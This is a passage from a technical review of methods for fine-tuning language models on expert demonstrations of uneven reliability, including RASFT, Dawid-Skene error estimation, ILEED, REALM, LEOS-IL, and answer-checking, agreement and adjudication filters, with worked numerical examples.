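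DAIL changes the demonstration, while RASFT, or Rollout-Adaptive Supervised Fine-Tuning, changes how strongly the model imitates it. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, argue that copying one expert's route is useful when the model can't solve a problem, and may do harm when it already has a good route of its own. The model first attempts the problem several times, and a program checks the answers. If s is the share of attempts that are right, the expert's trace gets the weight

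W = W_min + (1 − s)(W_max − W_min)

The method adds the model's correct attempts to the training data with a fixed weight, then rescales all the weights for the problem to add up to 1. If, for illustration, the expert's weight ranges from 0.5 to 2 and each correct attempt has a weight of 1, the expert's share is 100% when all three attempts fail, 60% when one succeeds, 33% when two succeed and 14% when all three do. To save computing time, the method makes attempts only on problems of medium difficulty and uses the expert's trace alone for the rest.

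Two more factors multiply these weights. One shrinks the update as the model moves towards a trace and away from its starting point. The other, taken from an earlier method called DFT, is the model's probability p for each token. In plain SFT, the upward push on the expert's token is proportional to 1 − p. With this factor, it is proportional to p(1 − p), so the push on a token with a probability of 1% is a hundredth as large.

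Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 13.5% on six mathematics tests after ordinary SFT, 24.2% after DFT and 27.7% after RASFT. Most of the improvement over SFT came with the token factor, since RASFT without it averaged only 14.4%. Adapting the expert's weight to the problem also helped, as giving every trace in the pool equal weight lowered the average to 25.5%. The average rose to 29.3% with five attempts per problem but fell to 26.4% with nine. On the 7B version, RASFT beat the best alternative by only 0.3 points.

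The token factor is attractive for pooled write-ups because it reduces the influence of one expert's peculiar phrasing. But it does the same to a correct idea to which the model assigns low probability, such as a rare diagnosis, because that idea is also expressed in improbable tokens. The model would therefore learn the idea slowly.

### Wrong answers and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues tested which parts of training traces matter by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on deliberately altered versions of 4,618 correct QwQ traces, and on an equal number of traces with wrong answers. They measured accuracy as the average over four mathematics tests.

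| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5% |
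| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters far more than the content of its steps. This fairly describes the results for heavily damaged traces, except when every digit was replaced. The difference disappears with milder damage, where shuffling a third of the steps lowered scores about as much as corrupting 70% of the digits. Small gaps in the table also deserve caution because one of the four tests has only 30 problems. Three fewer correct answers on that test account for most of the difference between training on right and wrong answers.

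The model trained on fully shuffled traces began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. The traces containing steps from other problems are the nearest equivalent to reasoning that switches from one expert's argument to another's. They are a harsher test, though, because two physicians who disagree would at least be discussing the same patient.

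In a smaller check, Du and colleagues trained on 50 QwQ traces with wrong answers and got 21.2%, slightly better than the 19.3% from correct ones. Experts' errors could still be harmful, despite results like these. The base models already knew a good deal of mathematics and mainly learned from the traces to reason at length. A trace with a wrong answer can still consist largely of sound steps, and random digits teach no particular false rule. Neither experiment tested coherent errors, the kind that Krestnikov's models adopted.

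How much a complete structure matters also depends on the source of the traces. Li, Xi and colleagues deleted a random 10% of steps from each trace in their two sets. Performance fell more after training on the shortened gpt-oss traces, while training on the shortened DeepSeek-R1 traces worked almost as well as training on the originals, and sometimes better. Most steps in a tight chain of deductions depend on earlier ones, whereas a trace full of detours can lose some steps without breaking the argument. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) proposes trimming steps on purpose. A terse expert has already left out the detours, so trimming that expert's write-up is more likely to remove something the argument needs.

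### Fields without checkable answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and coding, where a program can mark the answer. RASFT can't run without such a check, and Miao and colleagues name open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem. With the 100 experts, for example, the developers could mark the model's attempts against A, but then, of the model's own answers, only A would enter the training data. They could instead mark each attempt against the conclusion of the expert who wrote that demonstration. A model that has learned the 50/30/20 split would then match the C-experts only a fifth of the time, so RASFT would treat C as a hard problem and imitate those experts more closely, whether or not they were right.

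DAIL can train without checking answers, and Mendes and colleagues tried it on HealthBench, the health questions from Borgohain and Mariathas's study. They used 1,529 training examples and gave the teacher the marking criteria as well as the expert's answer. The total score stayed at 0.16, while context awareness rose from 0.00 to 0.09 and instruction following fell from 0.63 to 0.57. The experiment tested only one small model and used a language model as the marker, but it gives little reason to expect the gains from mathematics to carry over.

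The tolerance for wrong content is even less likely to carry over. A model trained on a great deal of correct arithmetic can still perform well after training on a few thousand traces with scrambled digits. But the dose of an uncommon drug may appear only a few times in its training data, so it could learn a wrong figure from a single demonstration. Readers in medicine and law also use the reasoning, not only the conclusion. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) notes that the validity of free-form traces is hard to evaluate and considers this a worse problem in question answering, where users see the trace.

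Conflicts over wording and step size should arise in any field, so rewriting demonstrations in one style may still be worth trying. The risk is that the rewriting adds reasoning that isn't the expert's. There is usually a correct way to fill in a step that a mathematician skips, but when a surgeon writes that a patient is too frail and therefore should not have the operation, the missing step may be a judgement about how much risk is worth taking. A model asked to expand that sentence would have to invent the judgement, which would then go into the training data as the surgeon's own reasoning. Asking the surgeon to supply the missing step avoids this but takes more of the surgeon's time.

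## Weighting experts by estimated reliability

After rewriting demonstrations in one style, developers still have to decide whose conclusions the model should learn. If all experts' data get equal weight and the model samples at a temperature of 1, it is only as accurate as the average expert. Giving more weight to the best experts would make it more accurate, but developers can only measure who is best on cases with known answers, which they often lack. Several methods instead estimate each expert's reliability from the demonstrations themselves and turn the estimate into an expertise weight, a number that sets how strongly that expert's data affect training.

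### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The standard method comes from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were concerned with mistakes in patient records, and showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true response. If the right answers were known, one could count each observer's errors. If the error rates were known, one could work out which answers are probably right. The method starts with a guess and alternates between two steps:

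1. Use the current error rates to estimate how probable each answer is in every case.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate everyone's error rates.

Suppose five physicians each judge the same five cases, and every case has two possible answers.

| Case | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Physician 3 | Physician 4 | Physician 5 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | B | A | A, 4 to 1 |
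| 2 | B | B | B | B | A | B, 4 to 1 |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | A | A, 4 to 1 |
| 4 | B | B | B | A | B | B, 4 to 1 |
| 5 | A | A | B | B | B | B, 3 to 2 |

The vote shares can serve as the starting probabilities, so A has a probability of 0.8 in case 1 and 0.4 in case 5. A physician's estimated accuracy is the average probability of the answers that physician gave. For physician 1 this is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 5, or 0.72. Physician 2 also gets 0.72, physicians 3 and 5 get 0.64, and physician 4 gets 0.52.

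If A and B are equally common overall, a physician with accuracy a multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by a/(1 − a). That factor is 2.57 for physicians 1 and 2, 1.78 for physicians 3 and 5, and 1.08 for physician 4. In case 5 the odds of A are therefore (2.57 × 2.57) / (1.78 × 1.08 × 1.78) = 1.93, a probability of 66%, so A is now favored even though only physicians 1 and 2 chose it. Another round raises this probability to 94%, and further rounds bring it close to 100%, with physicians 1 and 2 rated as perfect.

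The full method gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of the probability that they give each answer, for each true answer. It can show, for instance, that a physician often mistakes B for A but rarely A for B. The example uses a simpler version with one accuracy per person, which *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) calls the one-coin model. Researchers have used the method with experts as well as crowdworkers. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies it to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health and dentists' assessments of teeth.

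The key assumption, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is that annotators' answers are independent given the true answer. Physicians 1 and 2 agreed in all five cases, and under this assumption the most likely reason is that both were right. But if they had learned the same mistaken rule from the same teacher, the table would be the same, and the method would still rate them as perfect.

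The method also assumes that the only feature of a case that affects an annotator's error rates is its true answer. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) relaxes this assumption by ranking cases by difficulty as well as annotators by ability.

A further problem is that the table fits two opposite accounts equally well. If every true answer were reversed and every accuracy a became 1 − a, the five physicians' answers would be exactly as probable as before. Even unlimited data could not settle which account is true, which statisticians call a failure of identifiability. Starting from the vote leads to the account in which most people do better than chance. That assumption is reasonable for crowdworkers, since *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* cites studies showing that they answer at random at worst.

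The more immediate difficulty with expert write-ups is that Dawid and Skene's method compares several people's answers to the same case, but most cases have a write-up from only one expert.

### Learning the task and the expertise together

A model that generalises across cases can help compare experts who handled different ones. Its prediction for a new case reflects what many experts did in similar cases, so an expert who repeatedly departs from these predictions looks less reliable. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, developed a method of this kind, called ILEED, for agents that play games or control robots. It uses a record of who gave each demonstration but no information about their skill.

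ILEED learns a policy π, which gives the probability of each action a in a situation s. It also learns two lists of numbers: f(s), the skills that a situation calls for, and ω_i, how strong demonstrator i is in each skill. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a total, which the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts into an expertise between 0 and 1:

ρ_i(s) = σ(f(s) · ω_i)

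The probability that demonstrator i takes action a is then

P(a | s, i) = ρ_i(s) π(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / (number of actions)

A demonstrator with an expertise of 1 follows the policy, and one with an expertise of 0 acts at random. Training adjusts the policy and both lists together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every expertise were fixed at 1, the method would be ordinary imitation.

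In one test, an agent learned to cross a grid with obstacles from ten simulated demonstrators, only one of them competent. Ordinary imitation earned an average reward of 0.18 and ILEED earned 0.91, out of a maximum of 1. The gains were smaller with human data. Six people of varying skill guided a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. Across seven selections of their data, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the best rival imitation method. On chess endgames, ILEED ranked five groups of players in the order of their ratings, although its expertise estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

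Letting expertise vary by situation helped in only one of the four experiments. Three simulated demonstrators had each mastered one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED earned 0.70 by combining their strengths, while the best demonstrator earned 0.44. When the demonstrators acted well half the time outside their own task, ILEED earned 0.86 and the best demonstrator 0.90. Scoring each skill separately therefore seems worthwhile only when specialists are weak outside their own field.

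ILEED has an identifiability problem of its own, which the 100 experts illustrate. If they all have an expertise of 1, the policy that fits their answers is 50% A, 30% B and 20% C. But if they all have an expertise of 0.4, a policy of 75% A, 25% B and 0% C produces the same split, because random guessing adds 20 percentage points to each answer:

- A: 0.4 × 75% + 20% = 50%
- B: 0.4 × 25% + 20% = 30%
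- C: 0.4 × 0% + 20% = 20%

A contested question answered by perfect experts looks exactly like a more settled question answered by careless ones. Other cases can help separate the two. If the same experts agree unanimously on another case, their general expertise can't be 0.4, because guessing would then have given every answer at least 20% of the responses. Beliaev and colleagues similarly prove that the best policy can be recovered if the skills each situation needs are already known, and if situations overlap enough that expertise in some constrains expertise in others. In practice, ILEED also has to learn which skills each situation needs, so the guarantee doesn't fully cover it.

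### REALM and its training weight

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, adapted this approach to fine-tuning language models on multiple-choice questions. Each annotator i has a single expertise score β_i, which training learns along with the model. If a question has K possible labels and the model gives a label the probability P_θ(label), the probability that annotator i gives that label is

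P(label) = β_i P_θ(label) + (1 − β_i) / K

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. A small change in the model's parameters that alters P_θ by ΔP_θ changes the loss by

−β ΔP_θ / [βP_θ + (1 − β)/K]

In ordinary SFT the loss is −ln P_θ, and the same change alters it by −ΔP_θ / P_θ. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the weight that REALM puts on each label, relative to SFT:

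w = βP_θ / [βP_θ + (1 − β)/K]

By Bayes' rule, this is also the probability that the annotator knew the answer and didn't guess, if the formula for P(label) is true.

Suppose there are four options and an annotator picks one to which the model assigns a probability of 0.05. If the annotator's expertise is 0.9, the label's weight w is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.025), or about 0.64, so the label still changes the model substantially. If the expertise is 0.1, w is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.225), or about 0.02, and the label has almost no effect. When the model already gives the chosen label a probability of 0.95, the weights for the same two annotators are 0.97 and 0.30. Labels from a low-scoring annotator can therefore reinforce the model's predictions but do little to correct them.

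### REALM on crowd labels

Ghiasvand and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5, a family of small language models, with 80 million to 780 million parameters. They used four datasets labeled by real annotators: personal attacks on Wikipedia discussion pages (WikiAttack), toxic comments from the same source (WikiToxicity), positive and negative sentences in film reviews (SentPolarity), and emotions in Reddit comments (GoEmotions). Each test had two versions, one with a single label per item and one with every available label. The second version also let them try majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method. The table gives test accuracy for the 250-million-parameter model.

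| Dataset | One label: unweighted SFT | One label: REALM | All labels: unweighted SFT | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid-Skene | All labels: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 84.7% | 92.4% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| WikiToxicity | 63.7% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| SentPolarity | 84.2% | 87.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| GoEmotions | 62.1% | 62.5% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

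On the first three datasets, where annotators differed widely in quality, REALM beat the strongest alternative by 2.9 points on average across two model sizes. The gain averaged 4.2 points with one label per item, where unweighted SFT was the only alternative, and 1.6 points with all the labels. On GoEmotions, whose trained raters were about equally good, the differences ranged from −0.2 to 0.4 points.

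Majority voting did worse than unweighted training on WikiToxicity (66.6% versus 70.8%). When unreliable annotators outnumber reliable ones on an item, majority voting discards the correct labels, while unweighted training keeps them, so they can still have some effect.

The gains look larger than a typical project could expect because of how the researchers chose the annotators. For each dataset, they used only those who agreed least and most with the verified labels, such as the bottom 150 and top 150 of the 4,048 WikiAttack workers. In an ordinary crowd, most annotators are nearer the middle, so there are smaller differences in reliability for a score to measure.

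A panel of qualified experts is probably more like the GoEmotions raters than like those extremes. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained hardly any of the variation in HealthBench grades, so a single score per physician would capture little. A score could still be useful if a few panel members work carelessly or outside their field.

### How a correct minority loses weight

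REALM also adjusts the scores themselves. The loss changes with β at the rate

−(P_θ − 1/K) / [βP_θ + (1 − β)/K]

An annotator's score therefore rises when the model gives their label a probability above 1/K and falls when the probability is lower. The expression does not depend on whether the label is correct. The score measures how well the model predicts an annotator's labels, which matches expertise only if the model is learning the right answers.

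Suppose the 100 experts divide into the same groups of 50, 30 and 20 on many similar cases. A model that has learned the split gives the largest group's answer a probability of 0.5, above the threshold of one third, so the scores of those 50 experts rise. The other two groups' answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, below the threshold, so their scores fall. The model then gives the largest group more weight, which shifts its predictions towards that group and may lower the other scores further.

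If every score starts at 0.9 and the model and the scores are updated in turn, the scores of the 20 experts fall to almost zero, and the model ends up at 62.5% A and 37.5% B. If every score starts at 0.8, the 30 experts who chose B lose their influence too, and the model ends up at 100% A. Whether those 30 keep their influence therefore depends on an arbitrary starting value. The 20 may also have been right, for example if only they knew of a recent trial.

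Ghiasvand and colleagues ran simulations in which the reliable annotator was in the minority, and REALM usually did well. Three artificial annotators labelled five question-answering benchmarks. In the hardest version, one was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%. With four options and random errors, the two poor annotators would agree on 28% of questions, but each would agree with the good one on only 12%, so a method that compares annotators could easily treat the good one as the outlier. When all three labelled every question, a model trained on labels from Dawid and Skene's method scored 19.4% on OpenBookQA, a four-option science test. Unweighted SFT scored 44.9% and REALM 56.6%.

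REALM probably succeeded because it also uses the questions. This lets a language model learn the pattern in the good annotator's labels, unlike random errors, which have no pattern. Across all the simulations, REALM beat unweighted SFT in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5.0 points on average. But Krestnikov's experiments on coherent errors showed that a consistent false rule is as learnable as a true one, so a school of experts who share a mistake could receive high reliability scores.

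PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, has only two options per question, so the two annotators who were right 10% of the time gave the same wrong answer on most questions. When the reliability scores adapted slowly, REALM's accuracy was between 39% and 42%, worse than guessing. When they adapted at least five times as fast, it was about 66%. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that slow-adapting scores have no influence until the model has already learned the wrong labels.

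The labels themselves gave no reason to prefer the one good annotator to the two bad ones. Fast scores probably picked out the good annotator because the pretrained model already leaned towards the right answers, and that annotator agreed with it. This would be little help when experts know something the model doesn't, or when the model learned the same misconception in pretraining. A developer with no verified answers also couldn't easily tell which speed was right.

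### Errors that don't look like guesses

REALM's formula assumes that annotators who make a mistake pick among the options at random, so the researchers tested two other error patterns. In one, mistaken annotators mostly chose the option listed after the correct one. In the other, which the researchers called systematic, each annotator's mistakes were always a fixed number of places after the correct option, and that number differed between annotators.

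They conclude that systematic errors were the hardest, with average gains for the 250-million-parameter model falling from 10.5 to 5.1 points. That comparison is misleading because the count of places wraps round at the end of the list, so on the benchmarks with two or three options, one annotator's "errors" are actually the correct answer. On the three benchmarks with four or five options, where this doesn't happen, the average gain over all model sizes was 7.3 points with systematic errors and 6.9 with random ones.

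REALM therefore tolerates at least this kind of systematic error. But these errors depended on an option's position in a list rather than its content. A real misconception seems plausible, and the model may also assign it a high probability. The systematic errors also differed between annotators, so they could not represent a school of thought whose members make the same mistakes.

Reliability is also harder to estimate on two-option questions because each label carries less information. Suppose the model gives a label a probability of 0.95. With five options, a perfect annotator is 4.75 times as likely as a guesser to choose it. With two options, the ratio is only 1.9. On PIQA, the annotator who was right 90% of the time received a score of only 0.28. When the researchers added more unreliable annotators, bringing the total to ten, REALM's accuracy on PIQA fell to 43.6%, while on OpenBookQA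 it led unweighted SFT by 32.3 points.

Even a well-estimated score isn't an accuracy. An annotator with expertise β is also right on some guesses, so if the model has learned the correct answers, the annotator's accuracy is

accuracy = β + (1 − β)/K

On OpenBookQA, REALM learned a β of 0.33 for an annotator with 50% accuracy. This is the correct value for four-option questions under Ghiasvand and colleagues' own formula, although they treat it as an imprecise estimate of 0.5. The score of 0.28 on PIQA is an underestimate, since the formula gives 0.8.

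A single score per annotator also doesn't capture specialisation. A cardiologist who is excellent on heart cases and mediocre on others would get an average score, and so too little influence on heart cases. REALM can instead give each annotator a separate score for each benchmark. Trained this way on three benchmarks at once, it beat unweighted SFT in all 27 configurations. Separate scores require someone to define the subjects in advance. Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest learning how expertise varies by question, as ILEED does, but do not test this.

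### From labels to written reasoning

REALM covers only tasks with a fixed set of labels, and Ghiasvand and colleagues did not test it on free text. The obstacle is the term (1 − β)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. A random guess among four labels has a 1/4 chance of picking any given one, but there is no comparable list of possible write-ups to guess from.

One workaround is to apply the formula only to conclusions and use the resulting weight for the whole write-up. This could work where every case ends in A, B or C, but a physician who reached A by faulty reasoning would have as much influence as one who reasoned well.

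Another is to replace random guessing with a reference model that predicts what an unskilled writer would produce. Ghiasvand and colleagues say that free text would need something similar, with a reference probability for each token. For a complete write-up y, the formula would become

P(y) = βP_θ(y) + (1 − β)P_ref(y)

Small differences per token then compound. If the model gives each of 400 tokens a probability 2% lower than the reference model does, P_θ(y) is about 3,000 times smaller than P_ref(y), and an expert with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of about 0.003. If the probabilities are 2% higher, the weight is almost 1. Ordinary differences in phrasing change token probabilities by more than 2%, so the weight would depend mostly on style. Calculating a weight for each token avoids these extremes, but an expert with unusual prose would still look unreliable.

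A usable version would need to score claims and inferences separately from wording. It would also need some cases written up by several experts, to show whether an expert differs from the others in substance or only in wording. Neither change would help a correct minority whose reasoning the model can't follow. Helping them requires outside evidence about who is right.

### What a few questions to a human can settle

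Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, add a little outside evidence by asking a human expert questions. Their method, LEOS-IL, learns to control simulated robots from demonstrators of unknown skill. It assumes that every demonstrator mixes good actions with bad ones, and that the bad ones all come from the same unknown policy. Unlike ILEED, which models errors as random guessing, LEOS-IL therefore allows for consistent errors that demonstrators share.

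Pan and colleagues' method starts with random estimates of how often each demonstrator acts well. It trains a network to identify which demonstrator a recorded action came from. Because demonstrators differ in their share of good actions, this also separates the actions into two groups. The share of each demonstrator's actions that falls in the "good" group becomes the new estimate, and the process repeats. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is exposed to confirmation bias because it trains on its own labels. They restart it from new random values when the estimates for different demonstrators come out nearly the same.

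The two groups can also be reversed, with the bad actions labelled as good, which is the same ambiguity as in the table of five physicians. To check for this, the researchers show an expert five of the labelled actions. If most of the labels are wrong, they flip every label and replace each estimate α with 1 − α. One question worked about as well as five. The questions only establish which group is which, so asking more of them doesn't refine anyone's estimate.

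The estimates were accurate to within 0.004 on average when the true shares of good actions ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. They were too high by an average of 0.03 to 0.13, depending on the robot, when the true shares ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, but the resulting ranking of the demonstrators was still correct.

After this stage, the robot practises in the simulator, with the learned labels as its reward. On a four-legged robot, LEOS-IL scored 6,085 in the wide-range test, while ILEED scored 1,428 and ordinary imitation 1,342. ILEED's poor result fits the view that it can't handle structured errors, but the comparison is uneven because ILEED didn't practise in the simulator. The researchers also gave LEOS-IL the true overall proportion of good actions, which was 10% in the low-skill test. When they assumed 20% instead, its reward in that test fell from 5,932 to 1,757. A developer working with real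 experts wouldn't know the true proportion.

For the 100 experts, one question could show which of two schools is right, if someone can answer it and one school is right in general. When surgeons disagree because they weigh the risks to a frail patient differently, no such answer exists. Measuring individual experts takes far more questions. An expert who is right on 16 of 20 verified cases has an estimated accuracy of 80%, with a standard error of 9 percentage points, so 20 cases each can't reliably distinguish an expert who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time.

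## Filtering, adjudicating and labelling demonstrations

An expertise weight affects every demonstration a person wrote. Developers can also judge demonstrations individually and delete, correct or label them. The table compares the five main ways of deleting or correcting demonstrations.

| Procedure | What goes in | What comes out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the final answer | Write-ups and an answer key | Write-ups whose conclusion matches the key | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and mistakes in the key |
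| Scoring by a model | Write-ups and scoring criteria | The highest-scoring write-ups | Errors that the scoring model shares |
| Filtering by agreement | Several experts' answers to each case | Cases on which enough experts agree | Shared errors, and agreement by chance |
| Adjudication | Conflicting answers to a case | One answer, chosen by a panel or a senior expert | Whether the rejected answer was also defensible |
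| Rewriting to a guideline | Write-ups and a written standard | Write-ups that follow the standard | Valid approaches that the standard leaves out |

### Checking the final answer

In mathematics and coding, developers often have a program or a model check each answer and delete the wrong ones. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found that none of the answer filters they tested did better than random selection on mathematics data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the 63,200 answers that DeepSeek-R1 had written to mathematics questions. The model averaged 64.8% on three mathematics tests when trained on a random half of the answers, and 61.4% when trained on answers that a GPT model had verified.

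Other results are mixed. On an earlier dataset by the same team, checking raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average from 62.1% to 64.5% but lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's from 45.0% to 41.9%. In *NaturalReasoning* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B did better on science questions after training on a smaller set of responses that matched a reference answer.

Deleting traces with wrong answers can make the trained model worse, because they come disproportionately from hard questions. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on all 1,000 collected traces solved 50.0% of the problems in one competition and 53.3% in another. A model trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers solved 43.3% and 33.3%. The filter had mostly removed long, exploratory traces on difficult problems. The comparison is uneven because the full set was more than twice as large, and each competition had only 30 problems,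 so the differences are two problems in the first and six in the second.

Rule-based checkers can also reject answers equivalent to the correct one, as *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes. Guha and colleagues scored one of their models on the same 500 problems with two answer-extraction tools and got 55.0% with one and 82.2% with the other. Filtering with a checker this unreliable would remove many good demonstrations.

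Even a perfect answer checker does not test the reasoning behind an answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully and Iyer (2026) used synthetic school mathematics, where a program can verify every step. They trained models only on valid traces, yet on the hardest problems 31.6% of the models' correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid traces had correct syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

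When a model can't find the correct answer itself, some developers show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. The resulting traces always pass a check of the final answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a strong model on such traces sharply lowered its accuracy. The traces tended to state the answer early and then justify it. The harm came mainly from the instruction to argue towards the answer, and much less from the model seeing it. Similarly, a physician who writes up a case after the biopsy result may leave out the doubts that a model would need to learn from.

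### When experts dispute the answer itself

An answer check compares each write-up's conclusion with an answer key, but the 100 experts disagree about which answer is correct. If the developers use A as the key, the check deletes all 50 write-ups that conclude B or C and keeps every write-up that concludes A, including any with faulty reasoning. If they chose A because it got the most votes from the experts, the check provides no evidence for A beyond that vote.

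A later outcome, such as a biopsy or autopsy result, adds evidence about whether a conclusion was true, which is different from whether it was reasonable at the time. If the available information made a clot 70% likely, physicians who diagnosed one would still be wrong in 30% of such cases. In those cases, filtering by outcome would delete their write-ups and keep the ones by physicians who had concluded, despite the evidence, that there was no clot.

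No outcome can settle the disagreement between the two surgeons. Even if the frail patient dies during the operation, the risk may have been worth taking.

Developers could remove every question that lacks a checkable answer. Guha and colleagues removed questions that asked for mathematical proofs, and the trained model's average score fell from 41.9% to 39.4%. Most of the fall was on coding tests, where proofs should matter least, so the fall may be noise. In medicine or law, the same policy would remove most of the contested questions, and the model would get no examples of how experts handle them.

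### Scoring by a model

Models can score demonstrations without an answer key, using methods such as SCAR, which scores them for consistent style. They can also score questions. Guha and colleagues kept the coding questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest and the mathematics questions to which a model wrote the longest responses. The best question filters improved average results over random selection by 4% for mathematics and 6% for coding. These gains came from choosing which questions to ask, so they don't show that a model can tell good expert answers from bad ones.

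A related approach is to find labels that a trained classifier confidently contradicts. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, tested it on three Russian text collections. Removing the suspect labels significantly improved the classifier on small, noisy data but did not help on large, fairly clean data. It always worked better than removing the same number of labels at random, so the method was finding real errors.

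Both approaches put a correct minority at risk, as REALM's reliability scores do. The primer on reasoning data also warns that superficial cues can sway model judges, which would favour physicians whose writing style the judge scores highly.

### Keeping only what experts agree on

Agreement filters need several experts per case. Suppose five experts each answer 1,000 cases. In 600 easy cases, each expert independently picks the same answer with probability 0.9. The other 400 are evenly contested between two answers. The developers keep a case if at least four of the five experts agree. An easy case passes with probability

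0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.919

and a contested one, where either answer can win, with probability

2 × (0.5⁵ + 5 × 0.5⁵) = 0.375

The filter leaves about 551 easy cases and 150 contested ones, reducing the contested share from 40% to 21%. It kept these contested cases only because the five experts happened to lean the same way. In 25 of them the experts are unanimous, so a reader could not tell these from easy cases.

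Requiring all five to agree leaves 354 easy cases and 25 contested ones. This lowers the contested share to 7% but discards 41% of the easy cases.

If the experts are unevenly divided, the filter also exaggerates the lead of the most common answer. Suppose that on each of many cases, 50% of experts would answer A, 30% B and 20% C. If five experts are drawn for each case and the filter keeps the cases where at least four agree, 22.5% of the cases remain. The agreed answer is A in 83% of these, B in 14% and C in 3%. A model that reproduces the filtered data at a temperature of 1 will therefore answer A far more often than the experts do.

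The available tests of agreement filters use data quite different from expert write-ups. Guha and colleagues tried a filter based on majority consensus among a model's own answers and found no improvement over training on unfiltered data. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) examines methods that remove whole annotators, including one that scores each annotator by their average kappa with the others. As its subtitle states, filtering out supposed spammers distorts the distribution of labels. Someone who holds a minority view and someone who clicks at random can both have low agreement with the other annotators.

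*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical method that uses information about annotators' backgrounds to try to remove noise while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. In medicine, the groups might be specialties or training hospitals, though a systematic difference between two hospitals can also come from a mistake that one of them teaches.

### Adjudication by a panel or a senior expert

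Adjudication keeps the disputed case and settles its answer. A glaucoma project described in *Improving Medical Annotation Quality to Decrease Labeling Burden Using Stratified Noisy Cross-Validation* (2020) used this procedure for one of its test sets:

1. Three specialists graded each image independently.
2. In random order, each saw all the grades and could change their own, until everyone had made two passes.
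3. If they still disagreed, the median grade became the label.

In the second step, an expert who misread the image can notice the mistake. A junior expert can also defer to a senior one, and the final label doesn't show which happened.

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used adjudication to build training data. Three physicians independently chose the better of two answers to each of 7,034 health questions. They were unanimous on 55.2%, and the majority decided the rest. GPT-5.1 then drafted marking criteria to fit the preferred answer. One physician revised the draft and another audited it, and they repeated this until both accepted the criteria. This took one round for 75.3% of the questions and never more than three. The work took 632 hours and cost about $15,200, or just over $2 per question.

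Training on this data raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on the hard part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%. That comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much the adjudication contributed. Lyu and colleagues also trained on marking criteria, not written demonstrations. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends a better way to compare sources of labels, which is to train two models from the same base model, on the same cases and with the same method, changing only who supplied the labels. This design would also isolate the effect of adjudication.

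Evidence from medical images suggests that adjudicating a small share of labels can improve a model. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), specialists adjudicated only 0.22% of the grades for a set of retinal images. The developers used these grades to tune the model, and its performance improved significantly. How experts settle disagreements may matter less. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* compared labels that two pathologists settled by discussion with labels that a third pathologist decided. Models trained on the two sets had F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.790 and 0.791. The two methods produced almost the same number of positive labels, so there was little difference for the models to learn.

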